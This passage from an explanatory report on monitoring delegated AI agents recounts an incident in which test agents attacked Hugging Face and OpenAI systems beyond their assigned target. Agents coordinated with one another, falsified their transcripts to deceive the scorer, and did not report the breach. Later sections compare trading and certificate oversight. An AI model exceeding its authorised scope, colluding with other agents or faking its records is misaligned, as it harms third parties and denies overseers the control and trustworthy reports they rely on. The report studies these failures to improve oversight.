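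Responders got further with the 27 June alarm, tracing it to the right test and finding the message board. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, but the on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the staff may have mistaken signs of an attack for the test working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". All three of OpenAI's alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends, which may have affected who was available, although OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason.

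OpenAI responded much more firmly to the outage. It took the store offline, blocked the flaw that agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. This repaired the software but didn't change what the agents tried to do, and they reached the internet again by another route less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. The research model had trained while the first message board was in use, and on 8 July its agents built new ones. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

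### Each company had half of the evidence

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but didn't know which model was behind it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions, from 9 to 13 July.

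Investigators who took a system's name in the records as proof of who owned it could also have blamed the wrong people. The agents had used an outside system labelled CyberGym, the name of a security test similar to ExploitGym. On 30 July, according to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its account of who was involved, saying that an unknown third party had set up the system and chosen the label.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its transcripts contained the attack, often with the agents' own comments on it, but nobody there connected the agents with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

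The alarm on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by the earlier break-in at Hugging Face, in which those systems had played no part. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. It had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents stored their files.

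OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise the agents as its own, about 55 days after the internal team saw them reach the internet. It might have taken much longer without the later attack on its own systems, or without Hugging Face's records of the stolen credentials.

The sharpest fall in the agents' activity came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of them stopped at once. Monitoring did not cause this fall either. Wijk and colleagues identified 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all 11 had stopped by early that day. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

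### From alarm to stop on 19 July

The time between an alarm and a response also mattered. OpenAI's log for 19 July gives these times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

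The decision took more than five and a half hours, and the agents did some of their most serious damage in that time. The five-minute decision time in the earlier example of stopping an agent looks optimistic by comparison. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, so the tool itself was within the agents' reach. OpenAI reports that agents accessed these credentials, but not that they interfered with the tool.

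Stopping everything took longer still. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agent created it. They removed 22 such accounts in all and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

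Authority also outlasted the agents that acquired it. In a separate run on 19 July, a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the earlier agents could not have prevented this unless someone had also removed that material.

### Assignments without delegations

A monitor that followed recorded delegations would have shown about 1,200 separate chains, each running from OpenAI to one agent with an ExploitGym task. It would have shown no links between the agents, because OpenAI had not authorised them to work together.

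In practice, the agents had organised themselves. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that led back to the newer agent.

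In these assignments, the agents passed on goals, information and stolen credentials. They did not delegate authority, because none of them had any over Hugging Face. The record of grants would not show an investigator which agent had made the request, just as it would not show that B had asked C to make a payment.

Even a record of the assignments would have explained only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 sought information about the scoring or access to it. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not check them in detail. Still, most of the agents seem to have had their own reason, which came from the tasks OpenAI had given them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed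 on the board were among those 198.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. An overseer therefore can't rely on agents to report one another, even when they recognise a breach.

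The agents developed rules among themselves. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto of a riskier plan and went ahead when none came. Agent reviewers, like human ones, can miss a decision that comes too fast.

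After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders, because nobody with authority had vouched for the keys. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and then reported that it had followed a "SIGNED" authorisation.

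Other kinds of monitoring might have worked better than following delegations. New links between agents are hard to judge in a system that creates agents as it needs them, but in this test the normal number of links was zero, so even one message between agents was an anomaly. The agents' use of the store was also unusual. An initial inspection found that, apart from the messages, less than 5% of the entries in the part they used as their main board looked like ordinary use. But to detect any of this, OpenAI would have had to record which agent made each entry and treat a software store as a possible means of communication.

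### Altered transcripts

Many agents tried to falsify the record of their own work. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI's version of the test did not do this.

The agents found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or to show false output. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, such as one in which a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The steps the agent took to set up the deception were visible in the transcript and served as a warning, but a reader could not trust what came after them.

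A hash-chained log would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system wrote them. The best check is a record that the agent can't influence, such as the log of the service that received the command. Hugging Face's records provided that check for the attack itself.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's statement can be true only if its graders and monitors use a different record from the one the researchers received.

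Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries on the message board by 13 July. They could not rule out later changes, because agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had reset. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

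Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, it did not make clear that one agent had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The researchers noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less reliable than their counts of messages.

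### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have been faster?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This system reads the agents' actions and their chain of thought, which is the reasoning they write down as they work. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed cheating openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and did not include a false-alarm rate. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

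An earlier alarm would also have needed a better response. The agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt store just after midnight on 8 July, and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later. An alarm "more than a day" before the break-in could therefore have come as much as two days after they reached the internet. That would still have left enough time to prevent the attack, but the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, also left enough time, and the attack still happened.

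The new response rule may therefore matter more than the new detector. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alarms, the teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, teams that are in doubt pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the run continued. If OpenAI meets both targets, the pause would come about an hour after detection, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. But every false alarm the teams can't quickly dismiss will interrupt legitimate work.

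OpenAI also says that its commercial products' filters for dangerous cyber activity, which it had switched off for the test, would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the filters could detect an agent exceeding its authority, because the assigned task was itself a cyberattack. A filter that flags every attack can't distinguish an attack on the assigned target from one on Hugging Face.

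Auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions, is more relevant. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. In other preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. If this result holds, changing what the agents tried to do might have prevented more harm than detecting their attacks sooner.

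Reading the agents' reasoning may also become less useful. The agents tried to falsify their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Future agents may write less openly if they learn that somebody reads their reasoning.

### Two slower discoveries

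Other breaches took longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the same day that it linked its agents to the attack there, but Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its own and disclosed it publicly.

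On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the disclosure came at least three months after the first of them. This gap is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to detect the earliest breach, because it may have known for some time before disclosing it.

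Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios notes that both companies made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests the attack may have led them to search their existing records.

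## How are trading and web certificates watched?

Stock markets and web browsers have depended on delegated authority at machine speed for much longer than AI companies. In the US, brokers let clients trade on exchanges under the broker's name, and a client's program can send more than a thousand orders a second. On the web, browsers trust certain organisations to confirm websites' identities, and those organisations can authorise others to do the same. US markets combine compulsory checks before each order with a private record for regulators, while the web relies mainly on a searchable public record.

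### Trading under a broker's name

An exchange recognises each broker by a code, and brokers can let clients send orders under that code. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes several versions of this arrangement in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). With direct market access, the client's orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while with sponsored access they bypass those systems. "Naked" access is sponsored access in which nobody checks the orders before they arrive. In every version, the broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code.

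Naked access is like the manager in the purchasing example giving agent A her own login and not looking at what A buys. The broker might not know what its client was trading and could not stop the trades. Some brokers simply relied on clients' assurances that they had suitable controls. Clients wanted the arrangement because it was faster and cheaper and helped keep their trading strategies confidential.

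The SEC's main argument against it was about speed. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check before each order could have blocked them.

In November 2010, the SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls that block:

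- orders that would take a client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones
- orders that the client or broker is not allowed to place
- access by unauthorised people

The broker must control these checks directly, so a client can't raise its own limit. A narrow exception covers clients that are brokers themselves and are better placed to apply a particular check to the final customer. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

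The rule also requires brokers to send their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, which can reveal misconduct that no limit on a single order would catch. But the SEC considered controls inadequate if they applied only after the trade. The SEC's position is convincing for credit limits and obvious errors, which a broker can define in advance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

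The rule had been in force for about a year when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller orders (the children) and send those to the market. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order, and did not retest the function.

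In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had previously switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into over four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it didn't own the shares it sold. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

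Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the router.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders | They came before the router, and the fault was inside it |
| 97 automatic emails before trading opened, reporting "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
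| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed no limits, raised no alarms, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders |

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

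Comparing the totals of the parent and child orders would have exposed the fault, because the child orders added up to far more. A monitor can apply the same check to a lineage of delegations. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but nobody had built a way to pass this information to the router. The case therefore supports checking totals at the last point before an action takes effect, where the check can also catch faults in the software that passes the authority on.

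The Knight case also shows that a legal duty to have controls doesn't guarantee good ones. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. After an earlier error that cost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed only the system involved. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

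### The flash crash

Checks on single orders are much less useful when each order is legitimate. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The fall temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

Regulators traced the trigger of the May 6 flash crash to a firm selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other programs then passed those contracts back and forth without wanting to keep them, volume would rise and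 the first program would sell faster.

The firm was entitled to sell, and the program did what the firm had set it to do. Chilton (2010), then a member of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), also stresses in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit, because markets were already nervous and sellers were struggling to find buyers. A limit on how fast the program could sell as prices fell might have helped, but someone would have had to foresee the problem.

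The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings after 12 days, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). They needed nearly five months to determine the causes. SEC Commissioner Crenshaw wrote in her 2025 statement *Declawing The CAT* that the agency still did not know who was harmed.

One reason was that no record covered the whole market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators had to combine separate records for shares and options with data they requested from individual brokers. The brokers' data covered completed trades but not cancelled orders. Merging the records was slow and error-prone, and some could not be matched because they shared no identifier. Better records would not have saved all five months, because regulators also had to work out why so many programs reacted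 as they did.

### Linking an order to a customer

In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges to build a single record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges reported that it was fully operational in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. It covers orders for US-listed shares and options, and for shares traded outside the exchanges.

The CAT follows an order from firm to firm by matching the identifiers that each firm reports. In this simplified example with invented identifiers, a client's order passes through two brokers to an exchange.

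| Who reports | Event | Firm's own identifier | Identifier of the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 1 | Receives the client's order | B1-70 | none |
| Broker 1 | Sends the order to Broker 2 | B1-70 | R-5 |
| Broker 2 | Receives the order from Broker 1 | B2-31 | R-5 |
| Broker 2 | Sends the order to the exchange | B2-31 | R-9 |
| Exchange | Receives the order and carries it out | X-88 | R-9 |

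Both brokers report R-5, so the CAT can connect their records even though they use different identifiers for the order. R-9 connects the exchange's records in the same way. The CAT then gives all five events the same order number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach".

If Broker 2 reports R-6 by mistake, the chain breaks. But because both sides report the handover, the CAT contains an unmatched record from each, which suggests an error. The SEC has asked whether the industry could save money by having only one side report, and whether this would make the record less accurate.

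The CAT also assigns each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. Suppose a trader places large sell orders through Broker 1 to push the price down, cancels them, and buys cheaply through Broker 2. Each broker sees only half of this scheme, but a regulator who searches for the customer's code can see all of it, including the cancelled orders.

The code does not reveal the customer's name. Regulators have to ask the broker for it, and brokers have ten business days to answer requests through the main electronic system. The CAT also records what happened to an order but not the client's trading limits, so regulators have to ask the broker whether the client exceeded its credit limit.

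The CAT is too slow to stop a loss in progress. Firms report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators get the raw data a day later and the corrected, linked data six days after the trade. Knight's losses took 45 minutes. Regulators therefore need the market access rule to prevent losses and the CAT to show how a loss spread through the market.

### Who pays for the record, and whom it exposes

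The SEC expected the CAT to process about 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $55.8 million a year to run. In 2024, it took in 154 trillion events. The 2025 budget was originally $248 million, but savings reduced it to about $188 million during the year. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, or about a dollar per million events at the 2024 volume. This budget excludes what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports.

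Some of the savings make the record less useful. In March 2026, the SEC approved a change that lets the exchanges delete data after three years, so an investigator who discovers a fraud four years after it happened may find the evidence gone. The change also relaxes some processing deadlines and requires partial links between events only if a regulator asks for them. The SEC (2026) estimates that the change will save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

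The industry has also fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on the two sides.

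The privacy dispute is about the CAT's ability to follow one person across the whole market, which is also what makes it powerful. The original plan would have collected names, addresses and social security numbers. The SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025, and in January 2026 it removed personal details from the plan altogether. Crenshaw objected that the 2025 decision was "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime." She argued that it would slow investigations and make victims harder to identify and compensate. Lofchie's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes another commissioner, Peirce, who wants people to be able to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

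Removing names does not fully answer Peirce's objection, because the CAT still records everyone's orders before there is any suspicion. But with names removed, a person has to make a separate request before anyone can connect a pattern of trades with a name. A delay of days is probably acceptable for most investigations, though it could be more serious in a crisis like the flash crash.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and other bodies that own it, and paying for it with money from Congress. Firms would keep reporting substantially the same data, according to the SEC (2026), so the CAT would still contain every customer's trading. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

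### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, it has to make sure the computer at the other end belongs to Google. The website presents a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a public key. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation whose job is to check that whoever requests a certificate controls the website.

Each browser relies on a list of authorities that it trusts directly, called roots. A root can authorise another authority to issue certificates, so a typical chain is

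root authority → intermediate authority → website.

A root can limit an intermediate to certain websites, but few do. As a result, almost any authority can issue a certificate for almost any website, although it is supposed to do so only when the website's owner asks. In the terms used for agents, its technical permission is much broader than its authority scope, which covers only its own customers.

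On 10 July 2011, an intruder took advantage of this and used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue a certificate valid for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in later that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and did not warn browser makers or the public.

The certificate was discovered at the end of August, about seven weeks after the intruder issued it, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome contained a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's websites, a protection most websites lacked. By the time of the report, someone had used the certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

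Investigators counted 531 false certificates. They could not be sure the list was complete, because the intruder had been able to tamper with DigiNotar's records. Browser makers couldn't just block the known certificates, so they stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. This also affected its honest customers, including the Dutch government, which had to replace its certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month.

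### How a certificate gets into a public log

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that the IETF published as an experimental standard in 2013. It does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. It makes it very hard to use one without leaving a public record. A certificate usually goes through these steps:

1. The authority prepares a preliminary version of the certificate, which browsers will not accept, and sends it to several logs.
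2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these promises in the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. A browser that connects to the website checks the promises. If there are too few from logs it recognises, it rejects the certificate.
5. Each log adds the certificate to its list and signs a new summary of the whole list.
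6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and look for certificates that the websites' owners did not request.

The summary comes from a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs until only one hash is left. For a log with four certificates, c₁ to c₄, the log first computes a hash of each:

h₁ = H(c₁), h₂ = H(c₂), h₃ = H(c₃), h₄ = H(c₄)

It then combines them:

a = H(h₁, h₂)
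b = H(h₃, h₄)
R = H(a, b)

The log signs the root hash, R. To prove that c₃ is in the log, the log only has to supply h₄ and a. A checker who has c₃ computes h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, and combines a with b. If the result equals R, c₃ is in the log. The checker needs two hashes here and only about 30 in a log with a billion entries. With a simple hash chain, the checker would have to work through every later entry.

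The tree also lets a checker confirm that the log is append-only, meaning that it can grow but nobody can change or remove earlier entries. Suppose the log adds c₅ and c₆. Its new root hash is

R′ = H(R, H(h₅, h₆)).

A monitor that kept R requests the hash of the two new entries, combines it with R and compares the result with R′. If someone had replaced c₂ in the meantime, h₂, a and R would all have changed, so the comparison would fail. Real logs also mark entries and combined hashes differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

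A dishonest log operator could still show one list to a monitor and another to a victim, or promise to add a certificate and then not add it. Browsers reduce this risk by requiring promises from at least two logs. Monitors and browsers would also have to compare what the logs send them. This remains one of the weaker parts of the system, because a browser that sent every promise to someone else for checking would reveal which websites its user visits. Chrome checks a sample of the promises received by users who have agreed to share this data.

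### A false certificate found in days, and another in 18 months

On 14 September 2015, the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery on 18 September, so detection took at most four days, compared with seven weeks for DigiNotar. Symantec said its staff had created the certificate during an internal test.

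The public logs also showed that Symantec had understated the problem. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec's next count added 164 certificates for other people's websites and 2,458 for unregistered domain names. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates. After further problems came to light in 2017, the main browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Chrome finished doing so in October 2018.

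The two detection times are not directly comparable. Nobody was attacking Google's users in 2015, and Google is unusually good at watching for its own name. At that time, Chrome required logging only for certificates with the most thorough identity checks, so a real attacker might have avoided the logs by choosing an ordinary certificate. Chrome closed this gap in 2018 by requiring logging for all new certificates.

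Four days can also be too long. The certificate for google.com was valid for only one day, so it would have expired before Google's announcement. An attacker could have read a lot of email in that time.

A later case shows that unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed for months when nobody checks the public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Any Cloudflare engineer could have found them in the logs with a single search, but nobody reported them to the company until September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also said that it received too many alerts to review by hand and had not turned them on for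 all its websites. The damage was probably small, because Microsoft was the only major browser maker that trusted Fina, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

### A private record and a public one

| | US trading | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants authority | Broker to client | Browser maker to root authority, which can authorise others |
| What happens beforehand | The broker's software checks each order against limits | The authority checks who controls the website, and browsers reject unlogged certificates |
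| Who can read the record | Regulators | Anyone |
| When the record is ready | Six days after the trade for linked data | Usually within 24 hours |
| Who is best placed to notice misuse | Regulators, who can see across firms | The website's owner, who knows which certificates are genuine |
| Main sanction | Fines and other legal penalties | Browsers stop trusting the authority |

Markets need both the prior checks and the record because an order can cause a loss within seconds, and because the record contains secrets. If the CAT were public, anyone could copy a fund's strategy or trade against it. A certificate contains little that is secret, since the website shows it to every visitor. (Companies do sometimes reveal an unannounced product by requesting a certificate for its name.)

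The SEC can also fit a sanction to the offence more easily than browser makers can. It fined Knight $12 million and left it in business. Browser makers cannot fine anybody, and removing trust from an authority breaks every website that depends on it, so a widely used authority can be hard to punish. Browser makers quickly removed trust from DigiNotar, a small authority. Removing it from Symantec, one of the largest, took three years from the first discovery, partly because so many websites needed time to switch.

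### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful idea from web certificates is that an unrecorded action should fail. Under most monitoring, an agent that avoids the gateway can still act without being recorded, but browsers reject a website's certificate if it isn't in the logs. A macaroon that requires an audit receipt for every payment would apply the same rule to C.

Companies could adopt the CAT's practice of having both sides report a handover. If A and C each reported the grant between them under the same identifier, a missing or altered report would stand out. The draft standards for agents' delegation records could support this, but someone would also have to require it. Exchanges and brokers take part in the CAT because the law requires them to, and even so, the system wasn't fully operational until 12 years after the SEC's order.

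The comparison is weaker for judging the actions themselves. An order consists of a security, a price, a quantity and a few other fields, so a program can tell whether it exceeds a limit. A certificate contains a name, a key and dates, and Google can compare it with a list of the certificates it requested. When an agent edits a contract or emails a customer, no field shows whether it has done something wrong.

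Even standard orders are hard to record consistently. Firms send data to the CAT in different formats, and the SEC reports that converting them causes problems for the data's users. Agents work with far more kinds of tools, and developers constantly add new ones.

A public log of agents' actions would also expose confidential business information. Companies could publish only hashes of the actions, but outsiders can't recognise a bad action from its hash, so they couldn't monitor agents the way they monitor certificates.

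Agent oversight also has no equivalent of the browser makers. A handful of them decide which certificates nearly everyone's software accepts, so a certificate authority that loses their trust loses its business. A cloud platform or payment network could exclude a developer's agents from its own services, but those agents could continue to operate elsewhere.

Some of what agents do is nearly as standardised as trading. Payments, new accounts, permission changes and delegations each have a few well-defined fields, so a company could strictly limit them and require logging now. In the office, this would cover C's payments to Vendor 1 and A's grants to B and C, but not the messages in which they discuss what to buy. Fixed fields would still not prevent a repeat of the flash crash, in which the sell order was legitimate and the damage came from how other programs responded to it.

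## Who may see the records, and what does the law require?

Suppose the manager also lets A admit a courier to the office storeroom once before Friday evening. A passes this authority to C, and C passes it to V, the agent that answers orders for Vendor 1. V passes it to W, an agent at a courier company. The chain is now

manager → A → C → V → W → storeroom door

and it crosses three organisations. On Friday afternoon the door opens twice, and a visiting contractor's laptop disappears from the storeroom.

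### What each party can see

The office has records of the grants down to V and of two uses of the same code at its lock, but it may not know that W exists. Vendor 1 has C's request and V's grant to W, but not the manager's original instruction. The courier company has W's log, which might contain an innocent reason for the second opening, such as a forgotten box. To find out who opened the door again and whether anyone had authorised it, an investigator has to combine all three sets of records.

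Other parties have only partial views too.

| Governance actor | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Grants and actions in its own systems | Grants made by other organisations' agents |
| Model developer | Text entering and leaving the models it hosts | Grants that never appear in that text, and what a tool did after the agent called it |
| Tool or platform operator | Calls to its own service, from many deployers | Why an agent made the call |
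| Auditor | Whatever a contract or a law opens to it | Records that nobody kept or mentioned |
| Regulator | Reports that companies must file, and documents it demands | Most activity while it is happening |
| Affected third party | The harm | Nearly everything else |

The model developer may have the widest view. If it hosts the models that C, V and W use, text from all three organisations passes through its servers. But its contracts may forbid it to combine customers' data, and it may delete the text quickly to protect their privacy. If a deployer runs a model on its own computers, the developer sees none of the text.

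*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this division of responsibility, control and knowledge a "many-hands problem". How easily the parties can fix it depends on what rules they share. Reid and colleagues distinguish between singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent; federated governance, where several organisations accept common rules; and open environments, where no central authority exists. If the office, Vendor 1 and the courier all traded through one marketplace, its rules could require them to use a common delegation identifier and answer requests for records promptly, whereas on the open internet the office can only ask for the records.

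### Monitoring the monitor

The office has no contract with the courier, and Vendor 1 may not want its customers to know which couriers it uses. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that the office monitor Vendor 1's ability to monitor the courier. This is transitive monitoring, and it would work like this:

1. Before any work starts, each pair of parties agrees what the delegate will report, how often, and who may inspect the underlying data.
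2. W reports the delivery to V.
3. V checks the report and signs a short summary of W's performance.
4. V includes the summary in its own report to C.
5. C checks V's work, and checks that V has vouched for W's.

In Tomašev and colleagues' example of such a summary, the sub-task is complete, its quality score is 0.87, and it used five hours of processor time. Liability follows the same path, so the office would claim its losses from Vendor 1, which would claim from the courier.

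The office also needs a reason to trust Vendor 1's checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify Vendor 1's monitoring process. A certificate is evidence that the process was sound when the certifier looked, but Vendor 1 may still not have followed it on Friday. Liability also gives Vendor 1 a motive to leave the second opening out of its summary. Vendor 1's signature on the summary would make the omission harder to disown later, but would not alert the office at the time. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their framework, and they list corrupted monitoring reports and collusion among the threats to it.

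Even honest intermediaries lose information. If each one notices and passes on 90% of the problems below it, the share that reaches the top through n intermediaries is

0.9ⁿ

or 90% through one intermediary and 59% through five. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. A single dishonest intermediary can hide everything beneath it. As with a gateway, someone could also escape notice by dividing a harmful project into harmless-looking sub-tasks.

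One remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. With a firebreak at V, the manager would have heard about the courier before the door opened, or Vendor 1 would have had to cover the loss. Making Vendor 1 liable settles who pays but doesn't tell the office what happened. It would help more if W also reported directly to the office under the same delegation identifier, much as both sides of a handover report to the Consolidated Audit Trail.

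### What the EU AI Act requires

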